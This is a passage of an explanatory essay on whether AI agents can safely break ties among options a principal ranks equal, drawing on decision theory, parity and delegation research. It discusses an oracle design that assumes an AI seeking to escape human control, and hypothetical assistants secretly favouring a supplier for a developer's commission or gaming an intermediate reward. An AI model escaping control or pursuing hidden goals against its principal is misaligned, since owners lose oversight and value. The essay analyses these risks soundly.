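# Is It Safe to Let an AI Choose Only Among Options You Rank Equal?

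## What it means to let an AI choose only among equals

Tie-breaking discretion is the authority to choose only among options that someone else has ranked as equally good. People often assume that an AI system can do little harm with such narrow authority, because it can never pick anything its owner considers worse. Whether they are right depends partly on when two options count as equally good, which philosophers debate in decision theory and the philosophy of value. It also depends on how AI systems behave when they shop, write code or suggest words for people.

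The owner of a small office might have an AI assistant buy her supplies. She needs a carton of printer paper and has three $40 offers for the same brand. Under offers A and B, which come from different sellers, the paper arrives tomorrow. Under offer C, it arrives in two weeks. The owner ranks A and B as equally good and C below both. The assistant may then buy either A or B, but not C.

Commercial products are getting close to this arrangement but don't quite offer it. On November 13, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its AI agents pay for goods without seeing the user's card details. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a security check for every purchase. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with something like a face or fingerprint scan (Constantin, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, 2026).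 OpenAI expects that people will eventually hand purchases over entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods (Reuters, *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases*, 2026). In June, OpenAI and the card network Visa announced similar plans, which included spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements (Axios, *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure*, 2026).

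An agent with tie-breaking discretion never has to work out which option is best, because it chooses only among options the owner has already ranked equal. If she instead lets it buy any paper under $60 a carton, offers at $40 and $58 are both allowed, though she would plainly rather pay $40. The agent then has to work out which permitted offer is best, and it can get this wrong by her standards.

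### Principals, agents and rankings

The principal, or owner, is the person or body that delegates a choice, and the agent, or assistant, is the AI system that chooses on the principal's behalf. A tie is a set of options that the principal's stated ranking puts at the same level. The ranking is called "stated" because the agent works from what the principal wrote down or clicked, which may not match what she would think on reflection.

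People who argue that tie-breaking is harmless usually assume that the owner's ranking is complete and transitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the standard definitions, which start from a single relation, "at least as good as", written ≽. The owner strictly prefers A to B (A ≻ B) when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. She is indifferent between them (A ~ B) when both hold. Her ranking is complete if, for any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. It is transitive if A ≽ C whenever A ≽ B and B ≽ C.

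Suppose the owner has compared paper offers A and B and found them equally good, and has compared B with C and found B better, but has never compared A with C. By transitivity, A ≽ B and B ≽ C imply A ≽ C. If C ≽ A were also true, then C ≽ A and A ≽ B would imply C ≽ B, which contradicts her strict preference for B over C. So A is strictly better than C.

When both properties hold, the options fall into levels, each made up of all the options that tie with one another. Any option an agent picks from the top level is better than every option on the levels below.

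Real rankings are often incomplete, usually for good reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who must choose one of five objects and knows which she likes best has no need to rank the other four. But if her favorite sells out, an agent choosing for her faces four unranked options and could easily treat them as ranked equal. That would exceed its discretion to break ties, because she never ranked those four as equal.

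Where she really did rank two options equal, she has no reason to take one over the other. In the 1984/85 yearbook of the Wissenschaftskolleg in Berlin, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of a bowl of candies that look identical to you. You may take only one, and you would rather have one than none. If choosing means choosing for a reason, you cannot choose here, so Ullmann-Margalit calls what you do "picking". The term comes from a paper she wrote with Sidney Morgenbesser, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Picking vs. Choosing*, says greatly influenced his own work. Sunstein thinks people pick all the time, in shops and even in voting booths, and that picking has the big advantage of being easier than choosing.

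This is a fair account of why someone would delegate ties, since the owner gives up no decision for which she had reasons. But something must still determine which carton the assistant buys, perhaps the order of the list, the wording of a product description or a random number. A uniform draw is a random choice that gives every tied option the same probability. A lean is a systematic tendency to choose one of the tied options more often than a uniform draw would. An agent can have a strong lean and still stay within its tie-breaking discretion.

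### Four reasons why options stand level

A mark of "equally good" can come from four quite different states of mind, and the agent receives the same mark in each.

The simplest case is true indifference, where the owner judges the two options exactly as good as each other, so any improvement to one would make her prefer it. She is indifferent between offers A and B in this way if she cares only about the paper, the price and the delivery date. If B were one cent cheaper, she would prefer B.

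Parity is a more disputed idea. Suppose the owner wants a picture for the waiting room, and neither a photograph of the sea nor an abstract print seems better to her. If the print becomes $5 cheaper, she is still torn, although she would rather have the cheaper print than the same print at full price. If the two pictures had been exactly equal, the discount would have settled the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the best-known case, which comes from Joseph Raz. A person chooses between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, and a slight improvement in the legal career does not make it the better choice. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, argues that such options may still be comparable. In her view, there is a fourth relation besides "better", "worse" and "equally good", which she calls being "on a par". Other philosophers attribute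 the same cases to vague language, to ignorance, or to options that cannot be compared at all, but none of these accounts, including Chang's, makes the two pictures interchangeable.

Other ties are near-ties, in which the difference is too small for the principal to notice or care about in a single choice. For example, the owner might reasonably mark a carton of 2,500 sheets as equal to one of 2,499. But judgments of this kind do not sort options into levels. *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) addresses this problem, which is usually illustrated with a row of 1,000 cups of coffee. The first cup has no sugar, and each later cup has one grain more than the cup before it. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbors, so each cup seems as good as the next. If indifference were transitive, the first cup would be as good as the last, which holds 999 grains, but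 someone who likes unsweetened coffee would disagree. A principal who marks near-ties as equal may therefore give her agent a set of marks that no transitive ranking could produce.

Finally, the principal may not know of a difference she would care about. Two toner cartridges sell at the same price, but one prints 1,000 pages and the other 2,000. The owner has not read the small print, so she marks them equal. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a preference with this kind of gap is resolvable in exactly one way, because there is one ranking she would reach if she looked. Some philosophers suspect that all the cases Chang describes are of this type, with the better option hidden. In *Hard Choices* (2017), Chang rejects that explanation for the typical hard choice.

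A principal can, to some extent, find out which kind of tie she has by discounting one option. A small discount breaks true indifference. It may not break a near-tie if it is too small for her to care about, but a larger one will. Parity persists even when she notices and welcomes the discount. Ignorance can look just like parity under this test, because an owner who suspects that the cartridges differ in some way may reasonably refuse to let $1 decide, but more information removes ignorance. Few people will run such tests on a carton of paper, and an agent that receives only the finished marks cannot run them.

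### Where AI systems already break ties

In current software, an agent's choice of tools comes closest to pure tie-breaking. *BIASBUSTERS* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses ten groups of five online services, where every service in a group can handle the same requests, such as for a weather forecast or a translation. A language model that needs a forecast has to call one of the five, and any of them will serve the user's purpose. This is still not pure tie-breaking, because the researchers rather than the user judged the services equivalent, and services with the same function can differ in speed and reliability.

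A coding agent that selects a library, a package of ready-made code, is further from tie-breaking. A developer asks for a program that reads spreadsheets, and several libraries would pass every test she has written, but they may differ in their licenses, who maintains them, and how hard they would be to replace later. The developer usually hasn't ranked the libraries, so the agent ranks them for her. If she had written "use either of these two, I don't mind which", the agent would only be breaking a tie.

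Depending on its instructions, a shopping agent may only break ties or may also judge which option is better. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents in a mock web store, showing them eight listings at a time for products such as staplers or toothpaste. The standard prompt told the agent that the customer had no particular requirements and that it should use its "best judgment" about what would suit a typical person, which gave it much wider authority than breaking ties. In another test, the listings were identical except that one was cheaper, so there was a right answer and no tie to break. One experiment in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a study of simulated markets run by AI agents, comes closer to tie-breaking, because the agents searched among three businesses that were identical except for their place on the list.

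An AI that shops for someone also tends to have a second power, agenda-setting, which means deciding which options the principal considers, in what order, or with what information. In the paper example, the owner saw all three offers and ranked them herself. An agent that searches the web and then asks her to approve one basket has already chosen which offers she sees. Her approval of the basket is not evidence that she considers the omitted offers worse or equal. Agenda-setting is not part of tie-breaking discretion as defined here, although one system may well have both powers.

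Autocomplete only resembles tie-breaking. When someone types "Thank you for" and the software proposes "your help", other endings, such as "your patience", would also fit. But they fit by the software's estimate of what is likely to come next. The writer hasn't said that the two endings are equally good, and they mean different things. She also makes the final choice, because she can ignore the proposal. A case closer to a real tie would be if she had told the software to write times as either "11 am" or "11 a.m.".

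A recommender system picks and orders the videos or articles that a person sees. When two articles have the same score, the system must still put one first, and whether this is pure tie-breaking depends on who the principal is. The score is typically a prediction, such as how likely the reader is to click. Ordering the two articles is pure tie-breaking if the principal is the company that runs the site and it has adopted the score as its ranking. It is not if the principal is the reader, because one article may be better for her even when she is equally likely to click on either.

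People hold this kind of power too. The US vice president may vote in the Senate only when the senators split evenly, and some other legislatures give their presiding officers a similar casting vote. But an evenly split Senate is not indifferent, since half the voting members want the bill and half oppose it. When the principal is a group rather than one person, a tie can hide fierce disagreement, and whoever breaks it may decide the group's most contested questions.

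### Three questions inside "safe"

The question of whether tie-breaking discretion is safe may be about whether a single choice can hurt the principal. The natural test is whether she would have been better off if the agent had chosen another of the tied options. With the two cartons of paper she would not, by her own ranking. With the toner cartridges, she might get half as many pages for her money. The usual consumer safeguards would not help her much. Constantin reported that users of ChatGPT Wallet keep their card's protection for eligible disputes, such as a defective item, but a cartridge is not defective just because it prints fewer pages than its rival.

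Many such choices together can hurt the owner even when no single one does. To check for this, it is useful to compare the assistant's whole pattern of choices with a uniform draw among the tied offers. Suppose the assistant buys from seller A every month for three years, while a uniform draw would have split the orders about evenly between sellers A and B. The owner had no objection to any of the purchases. But if the lost orders led seller B to stop delivering to her street, she may mind being left with only one supplier.

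The question may also be whether the agent's choices can hurt other people. The owner's ranking covers what she cares about, which need not include how seller B fares, the working conditions of its drivers, or anyone else her purchases affect. Two offers she ranks equal can therefore have very different effects on those people. The size of the effect also depends on how many principals use the same agent. One office's paper orders will not ruin a seller, but OpenAI says 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. If a widely used agent favors the same seller in every account when offers tie, another seller could lose nearly all the tied orders that pass through the agent, even though none of the buyers ranked its offer below the others.

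## The case that the arrangement is safe

The strongest case for letting an AI break ties begins with a short proof that doing so leaves the owner no worse off. The proof and its extension to near-ties, which limits the owner's losses, are reconstructed from standard decision theory. The supporting ideas come from published work on picking, delegation and the control of AI systems, though most of that work addresses other questions.

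### Exact ties cost nothing

If the owner's ranking is complete and transitive, we can assign each option x a number u(x) that represents how good it is for her. She prefers options with higher numbers and is indifferent between options with equal numbers. Let T be the set of options tied at the top of her ranking. If the assistant takes one option a in T where she would have taken another option b in T, she loses u(b) − u(a), which is zero because all options in T have the same number.

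The proof holds however the assistant picks. It could take the first offer on the list, always favor seller A, or even try to do the owner as much harm as possible, and her loss would still be zero. The argument appeals to people who worry about AI systems whose goals they can't check, because if the proof applies, nobody has to know those goals.

The proof compares tied options only with each other. If every seller overcharges for paper, the assistant will make a bad purchase, but the owner would have made an equally bad one herself.

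Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser reached a similar conclusion in their 1977 paper on picking, or taking an option without a reason to prefer it. Ben-Menahem (2020), in *Changing one's mind*, describes three cases in which the two philosophers think picking is rational:

- A shopper takes one of several similar cans of pickles. She would have been neither better nor worse off with another can.
- Someone faces two doors that look the same, one of which has a treasure behind it, and opens one at random.
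- A traveler could compare hotels in detail but just picks one, to save time and effort.

The pickles are an exact tie, and the reasoning about them restates the zero-loss proof in words. The hotels are more like a near-tie, because picking may leave the traveler with a worse hotel, but that loss is probably smaller than the effort of a careful comparison. The doors are harder to classify, because what lies behind them is very unequal and the person ranks them equal only because she doesn't know which is which. She can rationally pick at random because she can't do any better. But if she lets someone who knows where the treasure is pick for her, the result depends on whether he is trying to help her.

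All three cases are about people who pick for themselves, whereas the office owner delegates the choice. Stone (2014), in *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making*, lists four ways to decide when reasons don't single out one option: picking, deferring, randomizing and judging. He thinks each may be appropriate in different circumstances, so a defense of picking does not automatically apply to delegation.

Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser also took indifference more seriously than people who borrow their idea tend to. They call their paper in Social Research's *Rationality, Choice, and Morality* (1978) "a plea not to be indifferent to indifference." In the abstract, they point out that theorists usually add indifference to an incomplete ranking just to make it complete, and then give it no further thought.

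### A limit on the cost of near-ties

Most real ties are not exact, but the proof is easy to extend to approximate ones. Let e be the largest difference in value between any two options that the owner has marked as equal. She can then lose at most e on one choice and at most k × e on k separate choices.

Suppose she makes 200 purchases of $50 each and treats offers as equal when their value to her differs by no more than 1% of the price, or 50 cents. The most she could lose is 200 × $0.50 = $100 out of $10,000 spent, and only if the gap were the full 50 cents each time and the assistant always took the worst offer. If she tossed a coin each time between two offers 50 cents apart, she would lose $50 in total on average. So with two offers at a time, even the most harmful bias in the assistant's choices would cost her only $50 more than chance.

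The most she can lose rises with the number of purchases, but it stays at 1% of what she spends. A company that made 200,000 such purchases could lose up to $100,000 on a budget of $10 million. Whether that is a small loss depends on the company, but it can calculate the maximum in advance.

The number e must be at least as large as the difference in value between the best and worst options in the set. If the agent may serve any cup in the row of 1,000 coffees, e is the value to the drinker of 999 grains of sugar, not one.

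A small loss may be worth accepting to have fewer decisions to make. In *Second-Order Decisions*, Sunstein (2023) recommends minimizing the sum of the burden of deciding, such as time, effort and worry, and the harm from errors, meaning outcomes that are worse than they could have been. Choosing among exact ties can't produce such errors, so only the burden of deciding remains, and delegation removes most of it.

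With near-ties, the owner has to weigh the time she saves by delegating against the money she could lose. If comparing offers takes her two minutes per purchase, delegating all 200 saves her 6 hours and 40 minutes. That is worth even the worst possible loss of $100 if she values her time at more than $15 an hour.

Sunstein doesn't think a calculation like this settles the matter, because money, boredom, stress and regret can't be measured on a common scale, and people sometimes want to make a decision themselves even if someone else would make it better. He also observes that delegation often just moves the work to another person. Breaking a tie gives the assistant almost no work, because the owner has already ranked the options.

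Sending every tie back to the owner would have a drawback too, since an owner who has said "either is fine" might reasonably find it annoying to be asked again. Sunstein (2014) argues in *Choosing Not to Choose* that institutions may be acting paternalistically when they insist that people make an active choice they would rather not make.

### Choosing from a list of safe answers

The published design closest to a tie-breaking AI was meant for systems far more dangerous than a shopping assistant. It comes from *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017), where an oracle is an AI that can act on the world only by answering questions. To cover the worst case, the paper assumes that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, gets its highest possible reward for escaping human control, and has at least one possible answer that would eventually lead people to release it. An oracle free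 to give any answer would therefore give that one.

A "low-bandwidth" oracle can only select an answer from a list that people have drawn up to exclude any answer that might free it. In the most extreme version, the list contains only "yes" and "no". To allow more general answers, the designers could estimate how long a message must be before it could do harm, and permit only shorter ones.

As in the zero-loss proof, the protection comes from the list and not from the system's goals. But people put answers on L because none would free the oracle, not because they are equally good. In one of the paper's examples, the list contains companies on a stock exchange, and the oracle has to name the one whose shares will do best over the next week. If it named the worst one, it would still be safely confined, but an investor who followed the advice could lose a lot of money. The office owner, by contrast,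 has judged her paper offers equally good for her but hasn't checked whether any of them could do damage in some other way.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also require the oracle's reward to be episodic, meaning that the oracle optimizes only for the reward for its next answer. An oracle that optimized for its rewards over many questions might give a series of individually safe answers that are dangerous in combination.

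The same problem arises when several oracles each supply part of an answer. Suppose people are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, which is enough to distinguish 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and needs 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5, but nobody has established that all the 10-bit combinations are safe. The paper proposes verifying and rewarding each part before asking for the next. That works only where a part can be right or wrong. If the owner has no preference between sellers A and B, the answer "seller A" is neither.

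### When no single decision matters much

Another approach considers cases where an AI's individual mistakes are small, rather than restricting it to safe answers. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the AI's decisions. They care only about its average behavior over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. The AI may then behave badly for a while when it meets something new, but retraining corrects it before the damage adds up.

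Christiano also gives a more formal version. Let ρ be the largest difference that any one decision can make to expected utility, d the number of decisions the AI makes before people can use new data to retrain it, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is for the AI's total shortfall, compared with a fully aligned system, to grow no faster than ρ × d × √T. Going from 100 decisions to 10,000 would multiply the limit on the total shortfall by only 10, so the average shortfall allowed per decision would fall to a tenth. Mathematicians can prove bounds of this form for certain simple learning problems. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks, but has no proof.

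Buying paper seems to meet this condition easily. The formula grows more slowly than the k × e limit, which grows in direct proportion to the number of choices. That slower growth comes from retraining, which depends on someone being able to tell that one decision was worse than another. An owner who has marked two offers as equal will not report that she got the wrong one. Her tie-breaks may well be low-stakes, but she can't count on the correction that makes low stakes useful in Christiano's argument.

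A small price difference also isn't enough to make a decision low-stakes. ρ includes everything that follows from a decision, so a choice between two cartons at the same price could still have a large ρ if, for example, it determined which seller stayed in business. Christiano uses the low-stakes condition to make a research problem more manageable and doesn't treat it as a guarantee of safety. He warns that a situation can still deteriorate through many small changes if people don't understand what the AI is doing.

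### How much alignment a limited task requires

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines when a principal should delegate to an AI whose values may differ from hers. In the paper's model, the answer depends on how accurate the AI's beliefs are, how closely its values match hers, and its reach, meaning the options and situations open to it. The model assumes that both parties maximize expected utility. The paper acknowledges that real neural networks may not behave this way and offers its results as a benchmark.

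An agent must meet an extremely demanding standard before a principal can trust it with every possible decision. Under some technical conditions, Herrmann and colleagues prove that the agent must prefer option a to option b whenever the principal would prefer a to b after learning exactly what the agent believes and values. If she would then prefer a and the agent would take b, she does worse by delegating a choice between just those two, so a single disagreement means she can't trust it with every decision.

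Particular decisions require much less. In one of the paper's examples, the principal will be offered a bet that pays $1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. She thinks the chance of rain is 50%. The agent will estimate it at either 60% or 40%, but she is sure that the agent is much too cautious, and that it will rain if the estimate is 60% and won't if the estimate is 40%.

At a price of 50 cents, the agent buys only when rain is coming. This earns her 25 cents on average, whereas she would expect to earn nothing by deciding for herself. At 90 cents the agent never buys, although she would want the ticket if she knew the agent's estimate was 60%, so they still disagree about some tickets. But she wouldn't have bought at 90 cents on her own information either. Whatever the price, she does at least as well by delegating.

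Tie-breaking looks like an even easier case, because the theorem restricts the agent only where the principal has a preference. Where she is indifferent, the agent may prefer any of the options, provided she would still be indifferent after learning what the agent believes and values. An ordinary tie may not meet that condition.

Another of the paper's examples happens to involve this kind of fragile tie. The principal must take one of two bets on whether state a or state b is true. The first bet wins 1 in state a and loses 1 in state b, and the second does the reverse. She thinks the states are equally likely, so both bets are worth 0 to her. The agent is better informed, and assigns a probability of 80% to a when a is true and 90% to b when b is true. If it shares her values, it takes the winning bet in either state and she gains 1.

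Herrmann and colleagues use this example to explain why the principal would want to delegate. But if the agent had the opposite values, it would take the losing bet in both states, and she would lose 1. As with the two doors, this could happen even though she had correctly ranked the options as equal given her own beliefs. So when the agent knows something the principal doesn't, the zero-loss proof requires that the options stay equal in expected value for her once she takes account of what the agent knows.

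Tie-breaking is a small reach in the model's sense, though perhaps not in others. The owner supplies the options, so the assistant can't get into any situation that she couldn't have got into herself. This protects her from one danger Herrmann and colleagues describe, in which a capable agent has access to much worse options than its principal does. Reach can also help, because a principal may benefit from delegating even to an agent that tries to minimize her payoff, they point out, provided that its worst option is better than her best. An exact tie is the borderline case, in which the agent's worst option is as good as the principal's best.

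But an agent with few options can still have a lot of influence. In the betting example, the agent had only two options, yet the payoffs from a friendly choice and a hostile one differed by 2, the largest gap between any payoffs in the example. The model also counts only the principal's payoff, so it leaves out effects on the sellers.

### Five premises

The step from the proof to the conclusion that the arrangement is safe requires five premises.

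1. The ranking covers everything that matters to the principal. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of someone who cares whether it would be polite to take a biscuit, which no description of the biscuit alone will settle. A ranking that leaves such things out can assign two options the same number although she would prefer one of them. The premise also has to cover facts that the agent knows and she doesn't, as with the two bets.

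2. Choices can be judged one at a time. The k × e limit adds up separate losses, so it fails if the value of one purchase depends on the others. A list of safe answers has the same weakness when answers combine.

3. The principal alone supplies the options and the ranking. An agent that also sets the agenda, or influences how she ranks the offers, may cost her something before there is any tie to break.

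4. The agent stays within ties. The proof gives no protection against an assistant that buys offer C because it wrongly treats C as equal to A and B, or because it ignores the ranking.

5. Nobody else's interests are at stake. The function u measures only how good the options are for the principal.

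## The case that the options are rarely equal

The zero-loss proof is valid, so critics of tie-breaking discretion have to reject one of its premises. The easiest to doubt is that options the owner marks as equal really are equal. Her ranking may leave out something she cares about, or she may have marked two options as equal because she couldn't decide between them. Even options that are exactly equal for her may be very unequal for someone else.

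### What the ranking leaves out

Suppose the office owner ranks suppliers only by price and delivery date. Suppliers A and B both charge $40 and deliver tomorrow, so they tie. But A deletes its customers' phone numbers and order histories after 30 days, while B keeps them for seven years. If the owner had thought about it, she would have paid $3 more per order to avoid B's policy. An assistant that always buys from B therefore gives her $3 less value per order than one that always buys from A, and one that chooses by coin toss gives her $1.50 less on average.

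The k × e limit on her losses still holds if e includes the $3. But an owner who looks only at price and delivery would set e at zero. The $3 is also only what the difference is worth to her in advance, and she could lose far more if hackers broke into supplier B's records.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an AI that optimizes a goal that omits some of what a person cares about. The person cares about L attributes of the world and always wants more of each, but the goal she gives the AI includes only J of them (J < L). Resources are limited, so the AI eventually can't increase one attribute without reducing another. It keeps changing the world until it has achieved its goal as fully as possible, or it continues to improve on that goal without limit.

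If this process converges, every attribute the goal doesn't mention ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it further and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the goal does mention.

The lowest possible value need not be terrible, so a second theorem gives the conditions for serious harm. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction must be either impossible or bad for the person, and at least one attribute she didn't mention must be able to fall far enough. The robot then eventually pushes her well-being below any level we name, whichever attributes she mentioned, as long as she left at least one out.

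The paper's example is a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The system gets a score on each, and its total value is the sum of the four scores, whose squares can't add up to more than 100. The system does best by scoring 5 on each, for a total of 20. If its goal includes only revenue and engagement, it scores about 7.1 on each of those and zero on the other two, for a total of about 14.1.

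These theorems are about an AI that keeps optimizing, so they don't apply directly to one that only breaks ties. Suppliers A and B score the same on price and delivery, so the assistant has no reason to favor B, which keeps more data, unless it has some other goal.

But sellers may have a reason to neglect whatever the ranking omits. If keeping customer data is profitable, sellers that do so can charge less, and they may fill the top of the owner's ranking. She would then be worse off whichever of the tied sellers the assistant chose. The assistant may also have a goal that supplier B serves better, such as earning a commission for its developer. It could then choose B every time without violating her ranking.

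Later theoretical work suggests that the size of an omission or error is a poor guide to the harm it does. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an AI's goal is correct except for a small reward for reaching a state that is useful only as a step toward the real aim. The reward for the real aim is 20 times as large, but a very long wait follows each time the AI reaches it. The AI therefore gets more reward by staying at the intermediate step. But optimizing an imperfect measure does not always end badly. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) distinguishes cases in which the true goal falls to its minimum from cases in which it stays below its maximum or even reaches it. The harm to the owner depends largely on whether the assistant's lean happens to favor the supplier with the better data policy.

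### When more information doesn't settle the choice

Sometimes the owner knows everything relevant about two options and still can't rank them, as with the two pictures for the waiting room. The $5 discount that left her torn was a small-improvement test, and it shows that the pictures are not equal. If they were exactly equal, any improvement to one would make her prefer it to the other, so she would have preferred the discounted picture.

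Suppose the print normally costs $100, and she marks the photograph as equal to the print both at that price and at $95. An assistant that treats her ranking as transitive will infer that she doesn't care whether the print costs $95 or $100. If two shops sell the print at those prices, the assistant could pay the extra $5 because it treats the two offers as tied.

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that current AI agents can't recognize incommensurable options because they are built to optimize. Wang calls two options incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equal, a category that includes Chang's parity but is broader. An agent with several objectives usually weights each one and adds up the scores, which gives every option a single number. Any two options must then be ranked as better, worse or equal. Another common method keeps every option that can't be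 improved on one objective without doing worse on another, but it doesn't distinguish equal options from incommensurable ones.

Wang gives the example of choosing between a vacation in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture. Suppose Lisbon scores 6 for cost and 4 for architecture, and Barcelona scores 4 and 6. The table shows the total scores under three sets of weights, and what happens when a small discount raises Lisbon's cost score to 6.2.

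| Weight on cost / architecture | Lisbon | Barcelona | Lisbon with discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.10 |
| 55% / 45% | 5.10 | 4.90 | 5.21 |
| 45% / 55% | 4.90 | 5.10 | 4.99 |

An agent that uses only the first row finds an exact tie, so the discount makes it choose Lisbon. But a traveler who finds all three sets of weights reasonable has no exact tie, and the discount doesn't settle her choice, because the third row still favors Barcelona. Wang suggests building agents that use several sets of weights. If all the sets favor the same option, the agent treats it as preferred. If they all score the options equally, it treats them as equal, and if the sets disagree, it treats the choice as hard. Wang presents this as a concept and leaves open whether it would work in practice.

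Chatbots readily tell users that a choice is difficult, but Wang thinks they are only predicting what a person would say, so this doesn't show that they have solved the problem. An agent also can't learn the difference just by observing people. Someone who books a trip to Lisbon may have preferred it from the start, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it after some thought, and the booking looks the same in each case.

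### Chang's objection to the coin flip

Chang argues in *Human in the Loop!* that flipping a coin is never "intrinsically permissible" in what she calls a hard choice, where the options are on a par. By "intrinsically" she means on the basis of how the options relate to each other, rather than an outside consideration such as saving time. She does think an agent may flip a coin if it is uncertain which option is better, if the options can't be compared at all, or if a vague concept leaves it indeterminate which to choose.

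Chang proposes designing machines that recognize hard choices. According to Wang, who quotes from the same chapter, the machine would then stop and wait for a person to decide. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project in which Chang and her colleagues are building simplified versions of such systems. In hiring, for example, the system would flag two applicants who are on a par, and the hiring committee would work out which values matter most for the job. The committee's answer would also shape how the system handles later cases. By August 2026, work was under way on versions that use language models and on others that use explicit symbolic rules, according to the McCusker Institute's notice for Chang's lecture *Artificial Intelligence and Value Alignment*.

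In an interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell (*Ruth Chang*, 2026), Chang accepts that choosing either of two options on a par would not be irrational. But she worries that people lose something when they leave such choices to others. She compares an AI that makes these choices to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career and spouse. The child becomes the person the parents wanted, even though each choice may be fine.

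In Chang's view, people can settle a hard choice by committing to one option, which gives them a new reason to take it. Swanepoel and Corks (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, retell her example of someone torn between becoming a philosopher and a trapeze artist. If weighing her reasons doesn't settle the choice, she can decide that her secret love of sequins will count in favor of the trapeze. Swanepoel and Corks argue that current AI systems can break ties but cannot create reasons in this way. Even if an AI could, it would be making the commitment in her place.

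The obvious reply is that someone still has to pick. Wang considers an arbitrary pick entirely appropriate when choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona, but often inappropriate for a grave choice, such as that of Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. Wang also notes that a self-driving car can't hand every hard choice to its driver, because that would defeat the car's purpose and could be dangerous. People have long let ordinary software make choices without requiring it to detect which ones are hard.

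Chang's position leaves some room for this reply. Her rule concerns only intrinsic permission, so an owner who wants to save time may have a good outside reason to let the assistant pick a picture. The rule also depends on her disputed account of parity. If one of the rival explanations in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, such as ignorance or vagueness, were correct, Chang's own view would allow the coin flip. Even then, an owner who is merely ignorant may do better to find out more than to flip the coin.

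Parity is therefore a good reason not to let an AI make choices through which people decide what kind of life to lead or what kind of organization to run. It is a weak reason to worry about letting an AI choose between pictures, and no reason to worry about letting it choose between identical cartons of paper.

### Equal for the owner, unequal for others

The choice between options that are exactly tied for the principal can still matter a great deal to other people. For example, in mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies rules for auctions, allocations and votes, a rule is "bossy" if a participant can change what others receive or pay while her own result stays the same. Paes Leme, Schneider and Zhang (2023), in *Nonbossy Mechanisms*, trace the idea to a 1981 paper by Mark Satterthwaite and Hugo Sonnenschein.

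Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal are moving into an office with three desks, one by the window, one in the middle and one by the door. Each ranks the desks on a form, and Ann gets her first choice. If she ranks the middle desk above the door desk on her form, Ben chooses next. Otherwise Cal does. Ben and Cal both like the middle desk best and the window desk least.

Ann wants the window desk and doesn't care how the other two are ranked, so she lets her AI assistant fill in the rest of the form. She gets the window desk whatever the assistant writes. But if it ranks the middle desk second, Ben gets that desk and Cal gets the one by the door. If it ranks the door desk second, they swap. Ann loses nothing, as the proof shows, but the assistant has decided which of her colleagues gets the desk they both wanted.

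In *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, Basteck and Lojkine (2026) offer a way to measure this. They call a participant's influence over her own result her freedom, and her influence over other people's results her power. By changing her form, Ann can get any of three desks, but she can bring about four arrangements for Ben and Cal. If Ben always chose second, Ann could still get any of the three desks but could bring about only three arrangements for the others. Basteck and Lojkine show that nonbossy rules keep people's power as small as possible relative to their freedom.

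The rule about Ann's second choice is unrealistic, but some common auctions are bossy too. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose one bidder values a painting at $100 and the other at $80. If both bid what it is worth to them, the first wins and pays $80. If the second bids zero instead, the first still wins but pays nothing. Bidding zero makes no difference to the second bidder, who loses either way, but it leaves the seller $80 worse off.

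Paes Leme and colleagues have in mind cases such as a broker who represents two buyers in one auction. If two possible bids are equally good for client A, the broker may choose the one better for client B. The broker has still served A as well as possible, so A has no reason to complain. An AI model that bids for many customers could easily be in the same position.

An auctioneer can prevent this by changing the rules. Paes Leme and colleagues prove that when a single item is for sale and nobody can be made to buy at a loss, only one kind of sale leaves no room for such hidden goals. In that sale, the seller approaches buyers one after another and offers each a fixed price to take or leave. The drawback is that the item may not go to the buyer who values it most. For a decision that everyone shares, such as where to build a hospital, the only rules that prevent the problem either let one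 participant decide or never allow more than two outcomes.

A defender could reply that delegation did not create the conflict between Ben and Cal. Ann would have had to put one of the desks second herself, and one of her colleagues would have missed out. This is a fair point about a single form, since the assistant makes things worse only if its choices differ systematically from the ones people would have made, or if it pursues some goal at a colleague's expense. But Ann's indifference can't rule out either possibility, because her ranking contains no information about what happens to Ben or Cal.

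### Could the owner refine her ranking?

A defender can accept these objections and advise the owner to improve her ranking. If she adds data retention, suppliers A and B no longer tie, and the assistant has to buy from A. Once she has noticed a difference, adding it often takes little effort. Suppose reading both privacy policies takes her 20 minutes. Compared with a coin toss, she would save an average of $1.50 on one order, which is hardly worth the trouble, but $54 over 36 monthly orders if each order with B costs her the same $3.

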